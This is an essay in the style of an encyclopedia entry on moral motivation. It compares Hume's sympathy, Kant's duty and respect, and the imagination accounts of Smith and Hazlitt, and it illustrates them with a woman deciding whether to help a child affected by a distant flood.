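# Sympathy, Duty and Imagination as Sources of Moral Motivation

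## What the disagreement is about

Moral motivation is whatever moves people to do what they judge to be right. Someone who judges that she ought to keep a promise usually feels at least some pull to keep it, and if she comes to think that a stranger's need matters more, the pull usually shifts to helping the stranger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a theory of moral motivation has to explain this regularity. Philosophers have explained it in very different ways, especially where one person acts for the sake of another. David Hume (1711–1776) began from feeling, Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) from duty, and Adam Smith (1723–1790) and later the essayist William Hazlitt (1778–1830) from imagination.

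Hume, Kant, Smith and Hazlitt each gave an account of moral concern, which is a disposition to act for another's good, or to avoid harming them, for their sake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, a man who returns a borrowed book on time because he promised to is acting morally, but not out of concern for the lender. He does act out of concern if he gives the lender a book because he thinks the lender will enjoy it. Concern can be mixed with other motives, and it need not involve sacrifice. A driver who slows down near playing children may also be afraid of prosecution, but her caution still counts as long as the children's safety is one of her reasons. Psychological egoists deny that anyone acts for another's sake, and hold that people help others only as a means to their own good. The four writers all rejected that view, so they did not disagree about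 whether moral concern exists.

### A child in a flood

Suppose a woman reads that a flood abroad has left a child without clean water. She will never meet the child, but she could pay for help by donating to a relief agency.

Moral recognition is seeing that a situation calls for or forbids an action, whether or not one then acts. It can fail before any question of willingness comes up. For example, someone might read that another person needs help and take it as mere information, like a weather report, without noticing that the need matters. Psychologists make a similar distinction. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* treats noticing an opportunity to empathise as a first step, distinct from sharing the other's emotion or taking their perspective.

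A person can see that she ought to help and still do nothing, so what moves her to act is a separate question. Philosophers often illustrate this with famine relief. Two people both believe they have a duty to contribute, but one writes a cheque to Oxfam and the other feels no inclination to. It is debatable whether their beliefs are really the same, but the case at least shows that explaining how people recognise a need does not by itself explain why they respond to it.

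Another question is whose needs count. The woman may be quick to help the children on her own street and never have thought that a child abroad has any claim on her. Or she may think the claims are equal but be moved less by the distant one. Hume accepted that feeling weakens with distance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* illustrates his point with earthquakes: one in China distresses an American less than one in Los Angeles, though Hume thought moral approval should not fade in the same way. So even within a single theory, how much someone's needs move a person can differ from how much she thinks they count.

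People easily confuse the question of what moves someone to help with the question of whom they take to count, as the parable of the Good Samaritan shows. A priest and a Levite pass by a man whom robbers have left for dead, and a Samaritan stops. On one telling, the sight of suffering overwhelmed the first two, who relieved their distress by getting away, while the Samaritan's distress turned into sympathy and he helped. On another, the Samaritan recognised the man as his neighbour, and the help followed from that. The first explanation is about what moved the Samaritan, and the second is primarily about whom he took to count. They compete only if someone adds that the recognition itself moved him to help, and Hume's followers and Kant's disagree about whether to take that step.

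### Feeling with someone and feeling for someone

Some apparent disagreements come only from inconsistent vocabulary. "Empathy" entered English in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Hume and Smith had only the word "sympathy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists at least four meanings of that word in Hume alone: the communication of feeling in general, contagion, the power of suggestion, and something close to benevolence. Psychologists have not settled their usage either. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025), the neuroscientist Tania Singer notes that no single definition of empathy exists and offers a set of working definitions that largely agrees with the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. The table applies those distinctions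 to the flood.

| Term | Meaning | The woman and the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | Catching another's emotion without deliberately thinking about their situation | Her husband is low after hearing the news, and her own mood drops before she knows why |
| Affective empathy | Feeling an emotion like another's because they feel it | She feels something of the child's fear, and knows whose fear it is |
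| Empathic concern | A feeling for someone in need, which need not match what they feel | She feels tender and worried on the child's behalf |
| Personal distress | An unpleasant, self-focused reaction to another's trouble | The article upsets her and she wants to stop reading |
| Perspective-taking | Working out or imagining how things are from another's position | She thinks through what a day without clean water involves for a child |

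Affective empathy differs from contagion in that it requires awareness of where the feeling comes from. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying has caught the other's distress, but presumably doesn't know that it began with someone else. Singer includes this awareness in the definition of empathy: the person is in an emotional state, the state resembles the other's, observing or imagining the other brought it about, and the person knows this. Some psychologists relax the requirement of resemblance. Martin Hoffman requires only that the feeling fit the other's situation better than one's own, so sadness at seeing a child play happily, unaware of a grave diagnosis, would count as empathy. The difference matters in the flood case because the child may be enjoying splashing about in the dirty water.

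Empathic concern is a feeling *for* another person. The psychologist Daniel Batson argues in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that it does not require feeling *as* that person feels. A bystander can feel a great deal for an unconscious accident victim, for example, although the victim feels nothing. The primatologist Frans de Waal replied that the other's situation has to become partly one's own, and that this resonance is central. Much of their exchange was about the word "empathy", which de Waal used for the resonance and Batson for the concern. They still disagreed about whether people must share a feeling before they can care.

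In one of Batson's experiments, undergraduate women at the University of Kansas read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" to recover from a badly broken leg. For some readers Kayla was a fellow student, for others a three-year-old child, a grown dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her, at 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. The women only reported their feelings and did not have to help anyone. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people feel concern only when they see themselves in the other. Batson proposes that people feel concern when they see a need and already value the welfare of whoever has it, and that this concern originates in parental care.

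Personal distress is also caused by another person's trouble, but it is focused on the self. In the first telling of the parable, the priest and the Levite feel this distress. It can grow out of affective empathy when the shared feeling becomes too strong, and it often leads people to withdraw, which the woman with the newspaper can do very easily.

These states tend to occur together. At the funeral of a friend's child, a mourner may catch the sadness of others, imagine what the parents feel, grieve for them, and also resent losing the afternoon. Questionnaires can partly separate these responses. In a sample of 259 people, *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect* reports correlations of 0.33 between personal distress and empathic concern, 0.32 between empathic concern and perspective-taking, and −0.12 between personal distress and perspective-taking.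 The scales were short and not very reliable, which tends to lower correlations, so the true overlap is probably larger. Even so, someone who scores high on one of these need not score high on the others, and a finding about "empathy" is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the researchers measured.

### Perspective-taking and two kinds of imagining

Perspective-taking is not itself a kind of concern. Chess players and good negotiators take their opponents' perspective to beat them. Batson adds that someone may imagine being in another person's place, conclude that they would have coped better, and think less of that person as a result.

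The woman can imagine how the child feels, or how she herself would feel in the child's place. Batson reports that the first kind of imagining has produced empathic concern in experiments. The second can help when she knows little about the child, but she may become so absorbed in her own reactions that she stops thinking about the child. She may also misjudge how the child feels, because she may imagine being stranded as an adult with a bank account and a passport.

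Writers often use the term "cognitive empathy" for any knowledge of another person's state of mind, which also obscures whether that knowledge came from taking up the person's point of view. A doctor can infer from a diagnosis of depression that a patient is sad without taking up the patient's point of view.

"Imagination" also has two senses here. It can mean forming a mental image, such as one of brown water and a small figure beside a plastic container. It can also mean taking up a standpoint and considering how things are for somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) illustrates the second sense with Napoleon. A person can imagine a scene in which she is Napoleon as if watching it, or she can imagine it from Napoleon's perspective. The woman may picture the flooded street vividly without thinking about what it is like to live there. She may also follow the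 child's worries and choices with hardly an image in her head, although philosophers disagree about whether imagining can do without imagery entirely.

Neither kind has to involve make-believe. Someone who reads that a building is on fire can picture the flames and also believe they are real. The woman is in the same position, because the child she imagines is real.

### Why the theory of motivation is a separate issue

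The Humean theory of motivation is the view that every intentional action requires a desire as well as a belief, and that belief alone cannot produce the desire. If it is true, the woman may believe that the child needs water, and even that she ought to pay for it, but she will not pay unless she also wants something that paying would help achieve. Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, though other desires may outweigh that motivation and depression or weakness of will may defeat it. If the woman says that she ought to give, is not depressed, and is not moved at all, an internalist will doubt that she means it.

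A philosopher can hold both views, for instance by arguing that moral judgements express desires. The Humean theory also needs a fairly definite notion of desire. If "desire" means any state that moves someone to act, then the claim that all action requires a desire is true by definition and can't help resolve the disagreement.

Despite its name, the Humean theory is separate from Hume's account of sympathy. The theory is about what any motive must contain. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the arithmetic alone would not move him to do it. Hume's account of sympathy, elsewhere in the *Treatise*, explains where some motives come from. He argued that people come to feel what others feel because a lively enough idea of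 another's passion turns into the passion itself.

Hume himself allowed for other sources. Among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures" he listed benevolence and kindness to children, and he described them as calm desires, which stir so little emotion that people mistake them for reason. The woman might therefore act on a desire that satisfies the Humean theory without having caught any feeling from the child. She might equally want her neighbours to think well of her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory does not fix which desire does the work, and reputation, self-interest and the welfare of others are all candidates. (Only the last would make her gift an act of moral concern.)

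Conversely, someone could agree with Hume that sympathy is how most people come to care about strangers, and still think that merely recognizing a need is sometimes enough to motivate help. So if people turn out to help without sharing anyone's feelings, that is a problem for an account based on sympathy, but not for the Humean theory. And a proof that belief can motivate on its own would not show that sympathy plays no part in motivation.

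### What each account puts first

On Hume's account, the woman in the flood case comes to feel the child's distress herself through sympathy, and this feeling prompts her concern. On Kant's, she can recognise that she has a duty to help even if she feels nothing for the child. On the imagination account, she comes to care by imagining being in the child's situation.

Hume, Kant and Smith all give a role to both feeling and thought. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume suspected that "reason and sentiment concur in almost all moral determinations", although he thought the final verdict probably rests on a feeling common to the whole species. Kant held that recognising the moral law produces a distinct feeling, respect, and he later described a duty to take an active, sympathetic part in the fate of others. Smith describes an observer whose imagining leads to feeling.

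The dispute is over which of sympathy, duty and imagination the others depend on for their power to motivate. For Hume, a person learns the facts through thought and is moved to act by feeling. For Kant, recognizing a duty comes first and produces respect. Smith and Hazlitt would expect that a warm-hearted woman who knew all the facts could still do nothing if she never imagined what the situation was like for the child.

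To separate duty from feeling, Kant describes a man who has lost all feeling for others because of his own sorrows, but who still helps them because he thinks he must. A follower of Hume can reply that a desire still moves the man, but one so calm that he doesn't notice it.

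## Hume: concern for others comes from sympathy

Hume first used sympathy in the *Treatise* to explain why people care about their reputation. In *Of the love of fame*, he described it as a propensity to take on other people's feelings and opinions, however different from one's own. Sympathy in this sense isn't itself a kindly feeling, and concern for someone in trouble is one of many feelings it produces. An angry face could spoil Hume's mood as easily as a cheerful one could lift it, and he thought he owed his hatred and courage more to company than to his own temperament.

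### How one person's feeling becomes another's

Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions include sensations and passions as a person feels them, and ideas are the fainter copies used in thinking. A toothache is an impression, and the thought of last year's toothache is an idea. Hume held that the two have the same parts and differ only in force and liveliness, so an idea that becomes lively enough turns into the feeling it copies. As evidence, he pointed out that people can make themselves ill by dwelling on illness.

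Suppose a man sees a friend open a letter with bad news. He infers her grief from her face, voice and words. At this stage he has only an idea of grief, and he thinks of the grief as hers. But he is also constantly and vividly aware of himself, and Hume thought that this makes his ideas of whatever is closely related to him more vivid too. His friend is a human being like him, she is in the same room, and he has known her for years. These relations transfer some of the vividness of his self-awareness to his idea of her grief, until the idea becomes grief that he feels himself. This can happen too quickly for him to notice.

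We can also infer effects from their causes. Hume, in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, imagined attending one of the more terrible operations of surgery, when surgeons had no anaesthetics. Before it began, the bandages laid out in order, the heating irons and the anxiety of the patient and the assistants would fill him with pity and terror. His mind would pass from the irons to the pain they were going to cause, and he would feel a version of that pain in advance.

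In *Of compassion*, Hume argued that people can even sympathise with feelings that nobody has. They pity a man more when he bears a misfortune calmly, they find a captive infant prince more pitiable because he doesn't understand his situation, and they blush for a fool who feels no shame. Hume thought that people imagine grief in cases of misfortune because misfortune usually brings it. He could explain concern for Batson's unconscious accident victim in the same way, but the explanation is a little strained because a bystander who "receives" a feeling that the victim doesn't have is really getting it from her own expectations.

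Sharing someone's pain also differs from wanting to help, as the priest and the Levite showed in the first telling of the parable. Collier (2010), in *Hume's Theory of Moral Imagination*, notes that Hume took compassion to include both a lively impression of another person's pain and a desire to improve that person's condition, and expected sympathy to supply both. *The Limits of Benevolence* interprets Hume as holding that another person's pain, communicated by sympathy, causes benevolence towards that person. Hume's example is a man asleep in a field who is about to be trampled by horses. Hume thought a passer-by would run to help him at once, though the sleeper feels no fear. The example is persuasive as a description of what people do, but it is less clear why the passer-by's sympathetic feeling should make him help when looking away would also end his discomfort.

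Hume relied on sympathy to explain concern for strangers because he didn't think anything else could. He accepted that people naturally want those they love to be happy, but in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?* he denied that anyone loves mankind merely as such. An Englishman in Italy befriends another Englishman, and a European in China another European, because they have a connection that few people around them share. Any person's or animal's misery can still affect us when someone brings it near and describes it vividly, which Hume attributed entirely to sympathy.

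The woman reading about the flood has little to prompt her sympathy. She cannot see or hear the child, who lives far away and has little in common with her beyond being human. Hume thought that pity depends largely on nearness and "even sight of the object", so he would expect a photograph to affect her more than a paragraph of text.

Collier finds support for Hume in brain imaging. Singer and colleagues stimulated people's hands through electrodes, then showed them signs that someone dear to them was in pain. Both produced similar activity in brain regions that respond to pain, and later studies found the same response to strangers' pain. These results fit the claim that an observer feels something of the same kind as the sufferer. They don't test the odder part of Hume's account, that the observer's awareness of herself supplies the feeling's liveliness.

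### Why reason alone moves nobody

Hume gave feeling this role partly because he thought that reason could not fill it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume defended his claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he applied the result to morality. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reason does only two things. It compares ideas, as in mathematics, and it works out causes and effects from experience.
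2. Comparing ideas moves nobody by itself. It affects action only by guiding people's judgements about causes and effects.
3. Learning that one thing causes another moves only those who already care about one of the two.
4. So reason alone moves nobody to act.
5. Moral judgements do move people, who often act because they think they have an obligation and hold back because they think an action unjust.
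6. Something with no power to move people cannot be the source of something that has that power.
7. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

In the flood case, reasoning can still direct a concern that the woman already has. She can use it to work out where to send the money, and if she then discovers that the relief agency is a fraud, she will no longer want to donate to it. Hume concluded that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse. This is the context of his remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought that when people feel torn between reason and passion, a calm desire that they mistake for reason is opposing a violent passion.

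Hume argued separately that passions cannot conflict with reason. Reason discovers truth and falsehood, and a passion is neither true nor false, because it doesn't represent anything. An angry person is no more describing the world than a thirsty one. A passion can rest on a false belief, or lead someone to choose means that won't work, but then the mistake is in the belief. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to accept total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. On his view, the callous person and the self-sacrificing one may reason equally well and differ only in what they feel.

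A follower of Kant will object that premise 1 leaves out reasoning about which ends to adopt. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, reports the charge that Hume begs the question, but replies that the rationalist has to show that this further process counts as reasoning and reaches definite conclusions. Premise 6 looks more vulnerable. Kauppinen points out that Hume needs this assumption and never defends it. Reasoning might produce a moral judgement that moves the person who made it, even though nothing in the reasoning did so. Hume already allowed something similar, since he thought that the mere prospect of pleasure or pain can excite a desire. Rachel Cohon has suggested that he meant only to show that telling virtue from vice is a different process from reasoning. That claim is easier to defend, but it rules out much less. Later philosophers have mostly rebuilt the argument around beliefs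 and desires.

### Partial feelings and impartial judgements

The relations that make Hume's sympathy possible also make it uneven. People enter more easily into the feelings of those who share their country, language, manners or character. They also respond more to people nearby, relatives (Hume treated blood ties as a kind of causation) and acquaintances. Hume noticed that men from good families who lose their money often prefer to do menial work among strangers. The relatives who look down on them are then far away, and the neighbours who do so are strangers. He inferred that contempt hurts most when it comes from relatives who live nearby. Collier quotes another passage from the *Treatise*, in which Hume says that breaking a mirror at home concerns people more than the burning of a house some hundred leagues away.

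Hume saw that his theory faces a problem because moral approval is not supposed to fade with distance. If people approve of the same qualities in China as in England, even though their sympathy varies, then it seems their approval cannot come from sympathy.

Hume's answer was the general point of view. A master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if he were as close to him. Similarly, a beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody thinks it has become less beautiful. To judge someone's character, then, people set aside their own position and sympathise with those who have dealings with that person, whether or not they are their own friends or compatriots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's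 *Kant and Hume on Morality* gives the example of an enemy's courage, which someone may hate because it threatens her and still approve of from the general point of view. Hume thought people adopt this standpoint for a practical reason. If they judged characters only from their own positions, they would constantly contradict one another and their own earlier judgements.

The correction does not always change the feelings. Hume wrote that experience teaches people to correct their sentiments, or at least their language when the sentiments are harder to change. A visitor may dislike a house because it is badly designed for its owner, yet be unwilling to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. "Sentiments must touch the heart, to make them controul our passions", he wrote, but they can shape our taste even if they stay in the imagination. The woman may think a relief worker in the flooded town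 as admirable as a kind neighbour, yet feel less warmly about the relief worker.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Collier argues that Hume seems to hold three claims of which any two rule out the other:

1. Sympathy with people's suffering is enough to produce lively concern for them.
2. Nobody can judge a distant person cruel without sympathising with that person's victims.
3. People do judge distant persons cruel while feeling little or no concern for their victims.

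Collier's main example is the emperor Nero, who murdered his mother. A reader today may feel more anger at a bully who steals children's lunch money in her street, but she doesn't think the bully is worse than Nero. Hume could not easily give up any of three claims: that sympathy produces concern, that judging Nero requires sympathy with his victims, and that people care little about strangers. He needed the first to explain pity, the second to explain moral judgement by sympathy, and the third because his theory of justice starts from it.

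Collier's solution is that Hume used the word "sympathy" for two processes. In associative sympathy, someone perceives another person's distress and comes to feel it, as in the operating room. Cognitive sympathy only requires her to consider how she would feel in a certain position, such as that of a Roman living under Nero. Associative sympathy produces concern, and cognitive sympathy is enough for moral judgement, so the three claims are compatible. The reader of Roman history never believes that she is in Rome, and Collier compares her to a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone but doesn't expect anyone to answer. He also cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two men who reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his plane left on time, the other that his was delayed and has only just left. Ninety-six per cent of participants said that the second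 man would be more annoyed, presumably without feeling seriously annoyed on his behalf.

Fiction looks like a counterexample, because audiences cry at tragedies they know are invented. Collier replies that associative sympathy can respond to an actor's face and voice, whereas nobody thinking about Nero hears his victims. Someone might also imagine being a victim so fully that she forgot who she was. Collier adapts Hume's reply to egoists, arguing that the feeling would then belong to the imagined person and would not explain her own judgement.

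This explanation works well for Nero, but the flood is a harder case. The woman believes that the child exists and is in danger now. She only has to pretend that she is nearby. Her weak response can't come from treating the child's suffering as make-believe, so Collier would have to explain it by the absence of anything to see or hear.

Collier's solution also raises a problem about motivation. If a corrected judgement rests on feelings a person would have in some other position, it may not move her in the position she is in. Collier quotes Barry Stroud's complaint that Hume never explained how a thought about merely possible feelings can lead anyone to act. The complaint is awkward for Hume because he had attacked rationalists on the same ground, and premise 5 of his own argument requires moral judgements to move people. Suppose a man could make a fortune by an act of great cruelty. He can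 see from the general point of view that a disinterested observer would condemn it, but he stands to gain from the act, so that judgement may not move him.

### What Hume has left to close the gap

Collier answers Stroud by going back to reputation. People sympathise with the opinions others hold of them, as well as with others' pleasures and pains. A man who sees that everyone would condemn his cruelty takes on some of their condemnation and comes to hate himself for the act. This is certainly Hume's psychology, and it probably does keep many people honest. But by Hume's account of the impoverished gentlemen, contempt hurts most when it comes from people close to us. If the woman's neighbours care little about foreign floods, wanting their good opinion gives her no motive to donate and may even discourage her. And if she donated to escape their disapproval, or her own, she would not be doing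 it for the child's sake.

Hume may have conceded less to Stroud than Collier's reading suggests. He also wrote that the interests people consider from a common point of view affect them more faintly than their own, but are "more constant and universal" and so counterbalance self-interest even in practice. He didn't say how often this happens, and a few pages earlier he had written that men seldom heartily love what is distant from them and doesn't benefit them.

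Hume's fuller answer for dealings with strangers was justice, which he called an artificial virtue because it depends on human arrangements. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he argued that untutored moral feeling makes partiality worse, because people blame a man who prefers a chance acquaintance to his own family. Possessions are also scarce and easy to take. People gradually discover that everyone does better if each leaves the others' possessions alone, and they settle into the rule without promising anything, as two rowers fall into a common stroke. Their first motive is greed, which a stable society satisfies better than constant theft does.

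Once a society grows large, its members lose sight of their own interest in following the rules of justice. They still notice when injustice harms them, and sympathy makes them disapprove when it harms others. Hume conceded that sympathy with the public interest is "too weak to controul our passions", though it is strong enough to make people approve and blame. Other influences therefore have to strengthen the motive. Parents teach children that dishonesty is shameful, politicians praise justice, and people learn how much their reputation depends on respecting others' property. With that training, an adult may repay a loan to a man she dislikes simply because it would be dishonest not to.

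The convention makes people reliable towards strangers they don't care about, but mainly in respecting their property. It doesn't by itself make anyone help, so the woman could follow every rule of justice and still ignore the flood. Hume did say that a rich man has a moral obligation to give some of his surplus to people in need, but he distinguished this from the obligation to respect property.

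Hume denied that duty could be the original motive of a virtuous action. He argued that an action is virtuous because of the motive it shows, so some other motive must exist before anyone can do the action for the sake of its virtue. For example, people blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows that he lacks an affection parents normally have. But Hume allowed that a person may act from duty alone once the natural motive is common among other people. Someone who feels no gratitude may hate himself for it and perform grateful actions anyway, hoping to acquire the feeling by practice or at least to hide its absence from himself. Hume could describe Kant's unfeeling helper in the same way, as a man who knows that most people would feel for someone in need and dislikes being an exception.

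This kind of duty is modelled on what people normally feel, so it is partial too. A man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins and his cousins more than strangers, and Hume thought that people ordinarily rank their duties in the same order. The woman would reproach herself bitterly for neglecting her own child but only mildly for neglecting one abroad. That seems about right as a description of most people. Readers who think the distant child has an equal claim will find it less satisfactory, because Hume gives them a way to admire impartial helpers but only a weak reason to expect anyone to become one.

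### Michael Slote's version

The contemporary philosopher Michael Slote tries to avoid the gap by basing moral judgement on a feeling that the observer actually has. He uses "empathy" for what Hume called sympathy, and in *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* (2010) he defends the word by appealing to current American usage. On his account, a kind person empathises with someone in need and acts accordingly. An observer who empathises with the kind person feels warmed by her warmth, and this feeling is moral approval. Disapproval is the chill an observer feels at someone's coldness towards others.

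Hume's observer sympathises with the people whom a character trait affects, while Slote's observer empathises with the agent. The difference shows when good intentions fail. If a relief worker's boat sinks with all its supplies, Hume's observer has no actual benefit to sympathise with. Hume had to add that we imagine the effects a trait usually has, so that "virtue in rags is still virtue". Slote's observer responds directly to the worker's concern. According to *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy* (2016), Slote also uses this empathy with the agent to explain how moral judgements motivate. Someone who feels chilled by other people's indifference will tend to avoid indifference in her own actions. If the woman feels that chill when a neighbour shrugs off the flood, she already has some motive not to do the same.

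Lori Watson, in *Comments on Michael Slote's moral sentimentalism*, objects that people can empathise with an agent and still judge the action wrong. Suppose a father steals medicine meant for another sick child in order to save his daughter. An observer may share his love and his terror completely, and still think that he shouldn't have taken it. Slote's theory allows a reply, because it doesn't equate approval with sharing whatever the agent feels. What matters is the agent's empathy, or lack of it, towards the people his action affects. The father was warm towards his daughter and cold towards the other child, and the observer can respond to the coldness as well. (Others have objected that disapproval is closer to anger than to a chill, to which Slote answers that anger is in several ways an unsatisfactory basis for it.)

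The reply succeeds only if the chill outweighs the warmth. The observer can see the father's devotion but may never see the child who goes without. If her empathy is as uneven as Hume thought sympathy was, the theft may leave her feeling mostly warm. She could correct for not seeing the other child by adopting something like the general point of view, but her disapproval would then rest partly on feelings she doesn't have, and Slote would owe Stroud the same explanation Hume did.

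## Kant: concern for others rests on recognising a duty

On Hume's account, someone who sees that a distant stranger needs help but feels little about it has only a weak motive to help. Kant thought that recognising a duty to help gives a person a motive, whatever she feels for the stranger.

### The grieving philanthropist

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant imagined a man who has always helped others out of sympathy. Then grief over a loss of his own extinguishes that sympathy. He still has the means to help, but other people's troubles no longer move him. He nevertheless tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps, simply because he ought to. Kant wrote that only now does his action have genuine moral worth.

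While the philanthropist still felt sympathy, nobody could have said whether he helped because he felt for people or because he thought it right, since both motives would have led him to do the same things. Kant takes the sympathy away to see whether the man will still help because he thinks it right.

Kant called sympathy amiable but held that, like other inclinations, it agrees with duty only some of the time. Vilhauer (2024), in *Kant on Rational Sympathy*, gives two examples in which sympathy conflicts with duty. In one, devised by Barbara Herman, sympathy moves an onlooker to help a thief who is struggling to carry off his loot. In the other, from Kant's lectures, sympathy so overcomes a judge that he fails to pass a just sentence.

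Philosophers dispute whether this makes dutiful help better than sympathetic help. The case also assumes that people can go on helping when their sympathy has gone. This is a psychological claim, and the case can't establish it because Kant invented the philanthropist. He conceded elsewhere in the *Groundwork* that experience never shows for certain that anyone has acted purely from duty.

For Kant, someone who helps his friends because he ought to may also enjoy it. The philanthropist's lack of sympathy only makes his motive easier to see. Many readers have mistaken the poet Friedrich Schiller's mocking verses for Kant's real view. In them, a man who likes serving his friends worries that his pleasure makes him unvirtuous, and is advised to despise them and then do his duty with aversion. As Paytas (2015) points out in *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs*, Kant later wrote that natural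 inclinations are good in themselves and that trying to root them out would be harmful and blameworthy. Kant also thought that a person who often does good to someone eventually comes to love him. Despite his mockery, Schiller praised a philosophy of life much like Kant's, which refers constantly to universal laws and so leads people to treat themselves as they treat others (quoted in Hildebrand 2023, *Feeling, cognition, and the eighteenth-century context of Kantian sympathy*).

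### Why a policy of never helping fails

Kant still had to show that there is a duty to help. Suppose the woman reading about the flood decides to ignore it, on the principle that she will use what she has for her own purposes and never help anyone in need. Kant called such a principle a maxim and asked whether the person who acts on it could also will it as a law for everyone.

A world in which nobody helps anybody is possible, and Kant thought the human race could survive in it, but the woman cannot consistently will it. She has purposes of her own, and like anyone, she may fall ill or lose her home before she achieves them. If she seriously wills those purposes, she also wills the help they may require. But if she wills that nobody ever help anyone, she wills that this help not come. She therefore has to give up the maxim of never helping, which means accepting that she must sometimes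 help.

Kant objects to the exception that the woman makes for herself. His argument can sound like a bargain for mutual help, but it doesn't assume that the child in the flood will repay her, and the child will never be able to. Vilhauer quotes a reconstruction by Jens Timmermann, in which a man who could easily help someone first wants to keep what is his. He then sees that if he may do so, everyone else facing the same choice may too, and he can't coherently want that.

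A proud man might say that he would rather die than accept help, and that he is content for everyone to live by the same rule. Kant's followers can answer that he has relied on other people since infancy and can't know which of his goals he will one day need help to achieve. This is a good answer to most people who talk this way, but it is less convincing against someone who really would abandon any goal he needed help to achieve.

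Kant restated his principle as a requirement to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. This gives the child a larger place in the argument than just someone the woman might help. If the woman ignores the flood, she isn't using the child as a means to anything, but Kant thought that this is not enough, because treating someone as an end also involves making that person's ends one's own, as far as possible. The child wants to drink, to be safe and to go home, so the woman has a reason to want these things for her.

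Kant held that this duty does not require anyone to support another person's immoral purposes. It also leaves people latitude in deciding whom to help and how much, so the woman need not give to every appeal she reads. When she does help an adult, she must go by his idea of happiness and not force a gift on him because she thinks it would be good for him. Kant made an exception for young children, so she can send clean water without first finding out whether the child would rather have something else.

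### How recognising a duty produces a motive

The woman may follow all of this reasoning, agree with it, and turn the page. Kant knew that people can judge an action to be good and still not do it. In his lectures he said that nobody would ever grasp how the understanding could gain the power to move the will, and that grasping this would be finding the philosopher's stone.

Kant took some time to decide even where moral principles come from. Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, traces his hesitation to an essay of 1762, which left open whether thought or feeling supplies them. In the same essay, Kant praised Francis Hutcheson, who had traced moral judgement to a moral sense. By 1770 Kant had decided that the pure understanding supplies moral principles. This made motivation harder to explain, because he now had to show how a principle of reason could move people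 as inclinations already do.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argued that a being with feelings must feel respect when it recognises the moral law. People produce this feeling in themselves by thinking of the law, whereas fear and liking come from the way outside things affect them. Kant did not try to explain how the law can motivate anyone, which he considered as insoluble as the question of how free will is possible.

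Respect begins with pain. Suppose the woman has been saving for a new kitchen. She naturally cares about getting what she wants, which Kant called self-love, and it is unpleasant to discover that the money should go elsewhere. Kant thought all rational human beings also tend towards self-conceit, which means treating their own wants as if they had the authority of a law. The woman does this if she assumes that wanting the kitchen settles the matter. When she recognises the child's claim, she sees that it doesn't and feels humbled. But she also sees that the demand comes from her own reason, and that she can act on it against her inclinations. Kant thought this raises her in her own eyes, and he called the resulting feeling self-approbation.

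Ware compares self-conceit to the illusion that the moon is larger near the horizon. People feel the pull of their wants from early in life and never stop feeling it, so their own happiness looks large whenever they deliberate, and they mistake its size for authority. The moral law corrects this mistake, but their wants still look large.

The uplifting part of respect matters because the painful part could not motivate anyone by itself. In Ware's example, a driver who wants to speed sees a police officer and slows down. He dislikes this, but the feeling comes after he has decided, so it can't be why he slowed down. If respect were only the woman's disappointment about her kitchen, it would also come too late to motivate her. Ware argues that her self-respect can move her because it is a response to what she has recognised, her capacity to act on reason.

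An obvious objection is that few people can remember feeling humbled by the moral law in ordinary life. Ware replies that Kant was describing what any rational being with feelings must undergo, rather than generalising from reported experiences. But he accepts that everyday life ought to show the pattern, and he finds it in Kant's description of a man who confesses to a wrong that only he knows about. The confession hurts the man's vanity, and he then finds that he can do without that vanity. The example fits well, but it involves someone who has done wrong. It is harder to believe that the woman, who has so far only read a newspaper, must feel humbled before she can donate.

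### Whether the feeling does any work

Kant's readers disagree about whether respect moves people because it is a feeling. Intellectualists, such as Andrews Reath, hold that recognising the authority of the moral law is enough to move a person, and that the feeling is only the effect of this recognition on her other desires. Affectivists, such as Richard McCarty, agree that the recognition comes first but think it moves a person only through the feeling it produces. On the intellectualist view, the woman would donate even if she could recognise the duty without feeling anything.

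The *Critique of Practical Reason* is easier to reconcile with the affectivists' view. Kant wrote there that the law has an effect on feeling which is "conducive to the influence of the law upon the will", and it is hard to see why he would have added this if recognition were enough. Ware agrees with the affectivists here, but he objects to McCarty's picture of respect as a force that has to outweigh the inclinations, because it describes the woman as an observer would and leaves out how the reason looks to her.

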